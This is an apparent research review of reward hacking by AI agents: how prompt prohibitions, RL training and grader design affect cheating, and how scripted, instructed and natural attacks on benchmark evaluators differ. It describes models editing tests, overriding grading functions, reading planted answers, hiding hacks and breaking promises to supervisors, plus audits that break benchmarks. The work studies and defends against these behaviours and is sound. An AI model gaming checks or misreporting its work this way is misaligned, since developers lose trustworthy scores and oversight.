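In 2025, METR tested four additions to the prompt for one RE-Bench task, which asks for a faster version of a program that trains a language model. It ran o3 20 times with each addition and counted the runs in which o3's first response described a plan to hack. Three told o3 to solve the task the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. These three made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs.

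The fourth prompt presented the task as helping scientists do research with real consequences, and o3 planned to hack in 14 of the 20 runs (70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 48 to 85 percent). With so few runs, METR could have missed a moderate effect, since a fall from 16 hacks to 11 could easily be chance. But it would have noticed an instruction that reliably stopped o3. METR acknowledges that the scientific story was contrived and that o3 might have behaved differently if it had believed the stakes were real.

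By contrast, *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) reports that newer agents rarely hacked machine-learning tasks when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. The hacks that did occur were of only a few types, such as making up results or reporting only the best random seeds. This observation comes from preliminary runs and is not a measured rate, but natural hacks were rare and limited enough that the researchers had to insert most of their examples artificially.

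The experiment by Roth and colleagues supports that remark and shows where it fails. They put a folder containing the reference solution and the tests into each task's workspace and logged every time an agent opened one of those files. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent opened at least one. Only the sentence added to the prompt changed between rows.

| Added to the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
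|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any "hacking vulnerability" | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't access solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read the planted folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

Gemini's rise from 47.7 to 59.8 percent could be due to chance, since each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs. Its failure to improve under either general warning is much clearer because the other four agents improved so much.

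Roth and colleagues consider the general warning against hacking to be the most realistic test, because a developer can't name a loophole that nobody has noticed. That warning roughly halves hacking for four agents and doesn't help with the fifth. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) told models not to use the exact exploit under study in each of eight settings. The exploit rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. Like Roth and colleagues, the researchers note that developers know less about the possible exploits in practice, so they expect weaker effects there.

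*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found an effect in the same direction in three puzzle games, including Wordle. All five models hacked less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and even less when it forbade hacking. The paper tested three paraphrases of each kind of prompt, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to one particular phrasing.

Naming the forbidden act nearly eliminated it in Roth and colleagues' study but barely reduced it in Prasad and colleagues'. The kind of rule probably matters. An agent can obey "don't read this folder" without judgement, but to obey a warning about overlap between users, it has to notice that averaging each user's past values creates such overlap, and then accept a worse score.

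### When honest work can't succeed

Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. In some tasks, two tests require different outputs for the same input. A program that follows the specification will fail, so any agent that passes the tests has cheated.

On one set of 103 problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent with the loosest prompt to 1 percent with the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. The loosest prompt asked for a function that follows the specification and passes all the tests. The strictest told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass. The stricter wording made no significant difference to performance on the original, solvable problems.

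Deleting "pass all tests" from the loosest prompt didn't help much. Both models still cheated more than 85 percent of the time, and they apparently treated passing the tests as the goal whether or not the prompt mentioned it. The strict prompt worked by telling them which of two conflicting instructions to follow.

Wording had much less effect on tasks in larger software projects. GPT-5 cheated in 54 percent of these tasks under a strict prompt and 66 percent under a looser one. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 50 and 55 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

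Giving GPT-5 a usable way to stop did reduce its cheating. The strict prompt told agents to stop if the tests were flawed, but the program running them kept reporting failures and asking for another attempt. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by submitting a set phrase that called for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar split when they let models skip impossible work. Rates fell sharply for OpenAI and xAI models, but the other models showed little or no benefit. Developers who want agents to report failures honestly should therefore give them a way to do so, as well as asking them to.

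### Hints and prohibitions that misfire

A prompt can encourage cheating without mentioning it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes experiments in which software repeatedly rewrote prompts to earn a higher reward. The researchers then removed the explicit descriptions of hacks from the resulting prompts. In a few cases, some of the hacking remained. One such prompt called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which led it to copy the script's answer to multiple-choice questions more often.

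A neutral prompt is hard to write because even a simple request to improve a metric can draw attention to the evaluator. "Raise the number that the evaluation script prints" does this, while "raise the test accuracy" doesn't mention the evaluator. Two researchers could both describe their prompts as neutral and get quite different rates of cheating.

Hu and colleagues studied prompts during training, when a prohibition has to compete with a reward. They trained four small open models on hard programming problems with a grader that the models could fool, for example by ending the test program before it recorded a failure. Every prompt described three such hacks. What varied was the comment that followed:

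- a request to hack whenever possible, to help the researchers test their environments
- a statement that the only goal was to pass the grading script
- no further comment
- a statement that such hacks were undesirable, with an instruction to solve problems normally
- the same disapproval, plus a statement that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks

Hacking became dominant under all five prompt wordings. By the end, almost all the programs that passed were hacks, and almost none passed a stricter grader. The two wordings that included prohibitions delayed hacking and reduced it modestly.

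The prohibitions had a larger effect on what some of the models wrote. The smallest Qwen model openly acknowledged 98 percent of its hacks when the prompt described them without comment, but at most 2 percent under either prohibition. It hid the rest or presented them as legitimate. Google's Gemma model still acknowledged about 90 percent when hacks were prohibited. The experiment is weak evidence of how well a prohibition works on a finished model, because the training rewarded disobedience. But it suggests that how often an agent admits to cheating is a poor measure of whether a prohibition works.

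### Does asking for a higher number give permission?

One view is that an agent told only to raise a number has permission to raise it by any means, because the developer chose the number, made the evaluator editable and wrote no rules. An agent working overnight also can't easily ask what the developer meant. METR suggests that models may treat some tests as games where an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

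Some of the behaviour that researchers count as cheating fits this view well. In the experiment by Roth and colleagues, the original prompt did not forbid opening the planted folder. The researchers say a note inside the folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. It seems to have thought it was allowed to look, or at least wasn't sure. Similarly, averaging each user's past values is a sensible way to predict the same users' future values, and it counts as cheating only because the developer cares about new users.

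The opposing view is that the agent correctly infers what the user wants. Every request leaves most of its conditions unstated, yet people understand it. A lender who asks for higher accuracy clearly doesn't want an evaluator that skips the classifier's mistakes. The people METR paid to attempt its tasks almost never cheated the way o3 did.

The best-known evidence for this view comes from o3's answers to a follow-up question. METR asked o3 whether its plan to return the scoring program's own answer adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, o3 reliably defended its hacks as what the user intended, so it wasn't simply answering "no" whenever METR asked.

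However, the ten answers all concern one plan, and METR asked for them afterwards. They show that o3 could recognise the problem when someone raised it, but not that it considered the user's intention while planning.

Records of what agents write as they work help to fill this gap, but researchers need to read them closely. Most of the agents that Prasad and colleagues tested showed awareness of their hacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of its hacked runs and explicitly questioned its validity in only 1.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7 percent of its hacked runs and submitted the result anyway. DeepSeek may have thought the method was fine, but that explanation is much harder to apply to the runs in which Sonnet raised doubts.

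Cheating is stronger evidence of disregard when the prompt explicitly forbids it. In the software projects used by Zhong and colleagues, Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, although the prompt forbade this in capital letters. But a model can break such a rule for a good reason. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a test that made a false claim about Python, and correctly explained the error. This broke the rule, but it probably restored the test to what it was before the researchers altered it.

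Other agents recognised that it was unclear what the user wanted, and chose the interpretation that suited them. GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in the forbidden folder, then noted that the prompt banned reading their contents but not running them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, after a warning about hacking, considered whether the planted solution might be an exploit and decided that using it was "valid problem-solving".

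The permission view is therefore plausible for borderline acts, such as opening an unprotected file, but weak for acts like replacing the grader with one that always reports success, because a capable model could hardly infer that a user wanted that.

### Telling misunderstanding from disregard

An explicit prohibition would reduce cheating both in agents that had misunderstood the request and in agents that knew what the user wanted but treat only explicit rules as binding. A fall in cheating after a prohibition therefore doesn't show which kind of agent was being tested.

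A better test would explain the purpose of the task without forbidding anything. The lender could tell one group of agents to raise the test accuracy, and tell another the same thing but add that the classifier will decide real applications from new borrowers. A third group would get an explicit ban on editing the evaluator. The explanation should reduce cheating nearly as much as the ban if agents cheat because they misunderstand the goal, but change little if they understand the goal and disregard it. METR's story about helping scientists was a rough version of this test, and o3 still hacked 14 times in 20 runs, which is evidence against misunderstanding as the cause, at least for that model.

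Before the work starts, researchers could also show the lender's request and a list of possible edits, some honest and some not, to a separate copy of the model and ask which edits the lender would accept. If it sorts them correctly and an identical copy then makes the edits it called unacceptable, ignorance of the lender's wishes is a poor explanation for the cheating. Researchers need the honest edits on the list to detect a model that objects to everything.

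The agent could still have forgotten the lender's purpose or never thought of it while working. METR left one task out of its count because it couldn't tell whether models were deliberately using forbidden operations or had forgotten the rule. To check, researchers could remind the agent of the lender's purpose just before it edits the evaluator and see whether it goes ahead.

The agent's final message also provides evidence of whether it believed it was allowed to edit the evaluator. An agent that believed this would have no reason to hide the edit, so it should report it as readily as a new learning method. Opus 5's offer to redo its work is consistent with that belief. If an agent edits the evaluator and tells the lender only that accuracy has risen to 0.95, its message is inconsistent with that belief, unless it omits its honest changes just as often.

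## Why would an agent cheat when nobody asked it to?

The best-supported explanation is that the agent learned to cheat during training. Developers train coding models partly on tasks that a program scores automatically, and a cheat that passes the program's checks earns the same reward as an honest solution. In experiments on small models, this kind of training has turned a very rare trick into the usual response. It is harder to tell whether large models have learned to pursue the score in general or have only picked up some bad habits.

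### How training rewards a cheat

In reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks, the model attempts each problem several times, say 16. A program called the grader scores each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the attempts with above-average scores more probable and the rest less probable. It repeats this for thousands of problems.

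In GRPO, a common version of the method, a number called the advantage sets the direction and strength of the adjustment for each attempt:

advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The formula uses only the score, so it treats a passing cheat the same as a passing honest solution. If one of the 16 attempts overwrites the tests and the other 15 are honest, the effect of the cheat depends on how many of those 15 pass.

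| Honest attempts that pass | Advantage of the cheat | Advantage of each honest pass |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 15 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0 of 15 | 3.9 | no honest passes |

If every attempt passes, the model learns nothing from the problem. If no honest attempt passes, training reinforces only the cheat, and more than twice as strongly as in the middle row. Problems too hard for the model are therefore especially likely to teach it to cheat, provided it tries the cheat at least once.

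### From 0.09 percent to 79 percent

Attempts to cheat can be very rare at first. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming exercises. The grader checked each answer by calling a function named `run_tests()`, which the model's code could replace by defining its own function with that name. The prompt mentioned the function but didn't tell the model that it could do this. Before training, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to in 0.09 percent of cases.

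The model found the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps. When training ended at step 200, about 79 percent of its answers to the evaluation problems passed only its own version of the tests. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. If each step used 256 attempts, the original rate would have produced only about 20 tries in the first 90 steps.

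When the researchers trained the same model on the same problems with the loophole closed, it almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning was therefore not enough to cause the cheating without a grader the model could fool.

With a prompt that explained `run_tests()` in more detail, the trained model cheated in about 21 percent of cases instead of 79 percent. This suggests that misunderstanding the function's purpose accounts for some of the cheating but not all of it, though the result comes from a single training run.

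### The two DeepSeek models

Outsiders usually can't rerun a large company's training with the loopholes closed, so they compare finished models. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, exploited shortcuts in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent interval 0.1 to 2.6). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from initial training to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). The gap was more than 11 percentage points in each of the four task families.

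The gap is too large to be chance, but the models differ in more than reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wasn't trained on the example answers, which can show a model how an assistant should behave. Perhaps V3 rarely cheats because of those examples, and R1-Zero would have cheated less with them. R1-Zero also reasons at length before acting, which gives it more chances to find a shortcut. For these reasons, Thaman calls the comparison observational.

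To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on the same example answers and then give only one reinforcement learning. A third copy, given reinforcement learning with graders it couldn't fool, would show whether loopholes in the graders caused the cheating.

Thaman found the same pattern at other companies. OpenAI's o1 (6.8 percent) and o3 both cheated far more often than GPT-4o. They rely much more on reinforcement learning, but they are also more capable. Anthropic's pair is harder to interpret because Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9 percent) is older than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0 percent), and Anthropic may have got better at preventing cheating in between.

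### A few bad examples

Cheating can also start before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic game in which they had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. Each model could edit both the file for its answer and the file containing the test, so it could cheat by making the test always pass or by changing the target to a number it could reach. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the test. They also checked the arithmetic separately but did not use that result in training.

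With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then retried the models that hadn't, this time training them before reinforcement learning on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. O4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test, so about 1.2 percent of the examples, fewer than 200, were cheats.

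The models still hardly cheated after this stage. Once reinforcement learning began, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80 to 90 percent of cases at their peaks, while the rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, stayed near zero. A few bad examples are therefore enough to lead some models, but not all, to cheat during reinforcement learning.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the training. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. This is good evidence that the 1.2 percent caused the cheating in that model. It also means that a model that rarely cheats before reinforcement learning may still cheat often afterwards.

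The cheating carried over to HumanEval, the set of short Python problems, without further training. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a judge model classified as cheating rose from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. On HumanEval the models hard-coded the expected answers, whereas in the arithmetic game Qwen2.5-7B had learned to disable the test.

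Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the score. That is plausible, but the models that learned to cheat also got worse at honest work, so they may have hard-coded answers because they had become weaker programmers. When the researchers penalised cheating in the arithmetic game, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38 to 15 percent. The penalty also preserved the model's ability to solve tasks honestly, so this result fits both explanations.

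### Does the model follow the grader?

A model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honest work. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about the grader. The paper calls the tendency to act on such beliefs "reward-seeking".

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the two copies behave differently, the size and direction of the difference show how far the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's. The researchers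 used documents rather than a statement in the prompt because a capable model might have treated the statement as false or detected that it was being tested.

They applied this method to saved versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't complete its coding task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

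| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More training had made the later version's honesty depend on what it thought would score well. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did.

The same trend appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, when averaged over 14 coding tests, though it was stronger in some tests than in others. The researchers found little change when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to invented documents.

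Training a model to cheat also seems to make it follow the grader more generally. On one of these style choices, the copies differed by 33 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and by 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model internally distinguishes easier-to-hack environments from harder ones. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

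The o3 results come from one training run, and the versions tested were not the one OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on scored tasks needn't produce a reward-seeker.

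### Why varied training may matter

The variety of training tasks may help explain such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, uses a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

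Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 attempts, split evenly across different kinds of task. If a trick works on only one kind, the model can practise it in 10,000 attempts when there are 10 kinds, but in only 100 when there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task, so the model can practise that in all 100,000 attempts either way.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, shows what this argument depends on. In its simulations, more varied training led to reward-seeking if thinking about the grader helped the model on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as more specific skills. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task honestly doesn't help a model that is thinking about the grader, which its author considers unrealistic. Varied training should also favour careful reasoning and other useful general skills, because they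 carry over between tasks too, so the argument isn't a case for narrow training.

### What the rival explanations predict

An agent may cheat without being asked because it has learned to pursue the score, because it is repeating a habit from similar training tasks, because it has run out of honest options, or by mistake. These explanations predict different behaviour when the lender tells an agent to raise the test accuracy.

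| Explanation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Pursuit of the score | Cheat by any route that changes the score that counts, and stop if it believes cheating will cost it marks |
| Habit | Use a familiar trick when the files resemble its training tasks, even if it gains nothing |
| Difficulty | Work honestly while accuracy is rising, and cheat when it gets stuck |
| Plain error | Make edits that lower the score as well as edits that raise it, without hiding them |

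*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, describes how a model might habitually mark difficult tests to be skipped, without ever thinking about reward. Qwen3-4B's behaviour looks partly like this, since it replaced the tests even for some problems it had solved, though it may have done so in case its answer was wrong. Habit is a weaker explanation for the cheating on HumanEval, where the models used a trick that the arithmetic game hadn't taught them.

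Evaluator locking could help show whether an agent edits the evaluator out of habit or to raise its score. If the lender tells the agent that a trusted copy of the evaluator will compute the final accuracy, an agent acting out of habit should keep editing its own copy, while one pursuing the score should stop and perhaps turn to the test answers.

Difficulty matters, since every model in Thaman's benchmark cheated more on the harder tasks. But it seems to bring out a tendency that is much stronger in some models than in others, most likely because of how they were trained. An instruction to improve a metric may be particularly risky because it has no stopping point, and an agent that keeps working will eventually run out of easy ways to improve the metric honestly.

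Most cheating by strong agents seems to be deliberate rather than a mistake. In Thaman's benchmark, models that show their reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72 percent of their exploits, often that the shortcut was more efficient. A model that reasons this way has chosen the shortcut on purpose, though it may not think it is doing anything wrong.

Error is a much more plausible explanation for tampering by the small models in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment. TinyLlama's developers describe no reinforcement learning on automatically scored coding tasks, so the model can't have learned to pursue a high score from a grader in that way. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat also dates from before such training became common. These models' 50 percent tampering rate does little to explain why o3 or Claude cheats, even if the edits look similar.

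A scripted attack has none of these causes. An easier task, a clearer prompt or better training might reduce natural cheating, but none of them would change a script's success rate.

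## What does a scripted attack establish?

A scripted attack can show that a route to a false score is open, but not how often an agent would take it or how well the agent's own version of the cheat would work. One formula separates these questions:

chance of a compromised score = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

A scripted attack always attempts the cheat, so its success rate measures only how often an attempt succeeds, and only for the cheat that the researchers wrote. In natural runs, the rate of successful cheating is the chance that the agent attempts a cheat multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Researchers can estimate these two chances separately if they also log failed attempts.

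In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks and checked all 2,912 runs for cheating. They found attempts in 38 runs (1.3 percent), and 8 of those 38 (21 percent) earned any reward, which is 0.27 percent of all runs. Multiplying the 1.3 percent attempt rate by the success rate of a script that always works would give 1.3 percent, almost five times too high.

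### Two defences, two rankings

Suppose that without any defence, the lender's agent tampers with the evaluator in 40 percent of runs and always succeeds. The lender is choosing between a filter that rejects suspicious edits and a prompt instruction to leave the evaluator alone.

Researchers write ten cheating edits, and two get past the filter. The sentence in the prompt stops none of the ten, because the scripted edits don't depend on the prompt. In natural runs, the sentence cuts the rate of cheating attempts from 40 to 2 percent, and the filter has no effect on that rate. The table assumes the agent's edits get past the filter as often as the scripted ones.

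| Defence | Scripted test (attempts × success) | Natural test (attempts × success) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% × 100% = 100% | 40% × 100% = 40% |
| Filter | 100% × 20% = 20% | 40% × 20% = 8% |
| Rule in the prompt | 100% × 100% = 100% | 2% × 100% = 2% |

The rule looks worthless in the scripted test but clearly better than the filter in the natural one, and both results are correct. For this agent, the lender should prefer the rule. But if the lender later switches to a model that ignores such rules, the rate under the rule goes back to 40 percent, while the filter still holds it to 8 percent.

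Using both the rule and the filter would give 2% × 20% = 0.4%, if agents that break the rule are no better than others at evading the filter. They may well be better, because an agent that breaks an explicit rule is probably trying harder.

The natural rate under the filter could also be higher than 8 percent. Each script tries once, but an agent can try another edit after one is rejected. If each try has an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is 49 percent (1 − 0.8³). The rate under the filter would then be about 20 percent.

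### The limits of "worst case"

Atinafu and Cohen measured the worst case among the attacks they scripted, although they describe the scripts as measuring "worst-case compromise capability". With both of their defences on, the upper limit on the success rate was 3 percent, but that limit applies only to rerunning the same scripts. The scripts aren't a random sample of possible attacks, so we can't infer that at most 3 percent of possible attacks would work, and a different kind of attack might succeed every time.

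For the same reason, repeating a script many times adds little once the script clearly runs reliably. Ten runs each of a dozen different scripts would test the defences better than 120 runs of one script.

The identical scripted results for TinyLlama and Qwen are no evidence about either model. GPT-6.2 Astra would have produced the same ones.

An agent's own attempts to cheat may be clumsier than a scripted attack. In the runs that Cole and colleagues checked, a model called Beam 1.0 renamed unchanged starter code to get it past a submission check, and scored zero all four times. GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the random seeds behind them.

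Agents can also cheat in ways that the people who wrote the script didn't think of. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found in its evaluation logs that some models had crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability, and others had looked up newer versions of the code they were working on. Scripts that only edit the evaluator and read test files wouldn't cover either. A script's success rate can therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for natural attempts.

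### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

One way to make "worst case" more meaningful is to write many more attacks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that automates this by directing a coding agent to break a benchmark. The experiments used Claude Code as the agent.

The agent first reads the benchmark's code and maps the points where a tested model's work reaches the evaluator. It then checks the code for eight types of flaw and records which tasks each one affects. Finally, it writes, runs, and revises a program that tries to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks.

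A language model writes the program, but the test is scripted because the finished program replaces the model under test. The program must start the benchmark the official way, without changing the benchmark's code beforehand, and use only the information and actions that a tested model would have. Without these rules, a successful exploit wouldn't show that an agent could do the same. But BenchJack can study the evaluator's code while it writes the exploit, an advantage many agents under test don't have.

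Wang and colleagues audited ten popular benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks, covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and other work. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of them. The exception was AgentBench, where BenchJack's exploit worked on 300 of the 903 tasks. The table shows the types of flaw that made these exploits possible. Some benchmarks had two types.

| Type of flaw | Benchmarks where it was a major flaw |
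|---|---|
| The agent and the evaluator share an environment | 4 |
| The evaluator trusts results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| The agent can reach the answers | 2 |
| The evaluator runs code that the agent supplies | 2 |
| The evaluator matches text too loosely | 1 |
| The scoring logic has gaps | 1 |
| The agent's text can sway a language model that acts as judge | 0 |
| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | 0 |

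BenchJack reported 219 flaws, but the total is a poor measure of how insecure the benchmarks are. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough to ruin all of that benchmark's scores.

Published scores on these benchmarks may still be accurate, because a model that doesn't cheat gets an accurate score even if the evaluator is easy to fool. Finding out how many models cheated would require examining their runs.

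A scripted attack's failure proves little about whether a benchmark is secure. After a coding agent patched each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack had found, that exploit's success rate fell to nearly zero on almost all of them. But when BenchJack searched the patched versions for new exploits, only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, two of the best-known coding benchmarks, were still highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to benchmark designs that run the agent and the evaluator in the same environment, which lets an agent get around most patches. They say developers have to separate the two.

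The researchers put the four benchmarks with the more secure designs through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of hackable tasks fell below 10 percent on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. One attacker, built on one coding agent, found no further exploit in those two, which is not enough evidence to call them "unhackable", as the researchers do. The other six benchmarks would probably do worse, because the researchers chose these four for their good results in the first round.

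### Telling a model to cheat

Researchers can also tell a model to cheat and leave it to work out how. This falls between a script and a natural run.

| Method | Who decides to cheat | Who decides how | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted attack | Researchers | Researchers | Whether a particular cheat works |
| Instructed cheating | Researchers, if the model complies | The model | Whether this model can find a cheat that works |
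| Natural run | The model | The model | How often this model cheats successfully |

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the checks on 1,968 tasks without doing the work. The models couldn't see the checking code. At least one model succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 percent.

Three strong models told to look for exploits broke 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack, which could read the checking code, got a near-perfect score on what appear to be the same tasks. Most of the tasks therefore had exploits that the three models missed. The scripted result greatly overstates the immediate risk from such models, though a stronger model might find more of the exploits.

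Knowing the code also made a difference within a single task. On KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for fast programs for graphics chips, attackers who could read the checking code found a way to slow down the program theirs was compared with, which produced a reported speedup of more than 93,000-fold. None of 49 attackers without access to the code found this exploit, although it did not strictly require access.

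Telling models to cheat can also reveal differences between them, which running a script can't. When Zhong and colleagues asked models to carry out a published KernelBench exploit from a description, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 62 percent of attacks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 44 percent. Both did better when they could choose their own method (76 and 61 percent), probably because some published exploits were hard to use on this task.

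However, models don't always attempt the attack they are told to make. Zhong and colleagues had a judge model read the 4,848 runs that passed the checks, and it classified a quarter of them as honest solutions, even though the models were told to cheat. METR (2025) had a similar problem while building MALT, a collection of labelled agent runs. It told models to underperform or sabotage their tasks without getting caught, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this much more consistently than DeepSeek-R1 or the Qwen models. A low success rate may therefore mean that the model didn't follow the instruction, not that the evaluator is secure.

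METR also warns that the resulting examples are often obvious and may be unrealistic. Researchers choose how many such runs to produce, so the number of cheating runs in a collection like MALT can't be used to estimate how often models cheat unprompted.

### Repairs that reject honest work

A defence can stop every scripted attack by rejecting everything. In their repair process, Zhong and colleagues therefore had one model attack the checks, another patch them, and a third attempt the task honestly to see whether the patched checks still accepted real solutions.

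On KernelBench, the researchers replaced the honest model with a fixed reference solution to save effort. This failed because the final checks blocked every attack in the evaluation but also rejected every honest solution from the two models tested. The reference solution still passed because it didn't use the standard method that the patches had blocked. After the researchers relaxed two of the defences, the checks accepted 98 percent of Gemini's honest solutions, the same as before the patches, and still blocked all the attacks.

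That result doesn't show how well the checks would stop attackers who can adapt, because the researchers collected the attacks once and replayed them against each version of the checks. BenchJack's patches also looked nearly perfect against old exploits. The attacker inside the repair process could read the code and was still finding new exploits when the process stopped after 14 rounds.

Terminal-Bench was harder to repair. On 77 of its tasks, the repairs lowered Gemini's success rate from 39 to 17 percent when it was told to cheat, but also from 76 to 65 percent when it was told to work honestly. A developer who tested only the attacks would have missed the second drop.

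### When to use which method

Scripted attacks are the best way to test a defence because every run tests it. On OWE-Bench, agents tried to cheat once in every 77 runs, and a run cost an average of about $74 in model charges. Collecting 100 natural attempts at that rate would cost nearly $570,000, and many of them wouldn't involve the defence being tested. A developer can run 100 scripted attacks for almost nothing and repeat them after every code change.

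Scripts are also useful for testing an evaluator against cheating that is rare but would do a lot of damage. If an agent tampers once in 10,000 runs, there is a 90 percent chance that 1,000 natural runs will contain no tampering. A script can still show whether the evaluator would withstand it.

Only natural runs can measure how often an agent cheats unprompted, and it takes many of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made no recorded attempts to cheat in 208 runs on OWE-Bench, but the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is 1.8 percent, which is higher than the average for all 14 models. Applying even a precise rate to real use requires further evidence.

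The methods work well in sequence. While building their tasks, Cole and colleagues told agents to get high scores without doing the work, and gave some of the agents the checking code. They then looked for cheating in ordinary runs of the finished benchmark, where no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. They had no unhardened version for comparison, so it's unclear how much the earlier attacks helped.

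A developer could also save every natural attempt and replay it as a script whenever the defences change. The scripts would gradually become more like what agents really do. Researchers can also use the saved attempts to make injected hacks, which test whether a monitor notices cheating rather than whether a defence stops it.

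## How do natural hacks differ from scripted ones, and can they be recognised?

Researchers who script a cheat know where it is and what it is for, but when an agent cheats on its own, someone has to find the act in a long record and decide whether it counts as cheating. Monitors detect obvious cheats fairly well, such as test answers copied into a short program, but they do much worse on long research runs. Some natural cheats are hard to recognise even for people who know the task.

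### The differences, feature by feature

The table includes injected hacks, which researchers insert into the record of an honest run, because they are a common way to test monitors.

| Feature | Scripted attack | Injected hack | Natural hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every run | As often as researchers choose | From none to nearly all runs, depending on the agent and task |
| Variety | Cheats that researchers thought of | A planned range of types | Often only a few types, but sometimes unforeseen ones |
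| Timing | Fixed in advance | Wherever researchers put it | Often after honest work fails, sometimes from the start |
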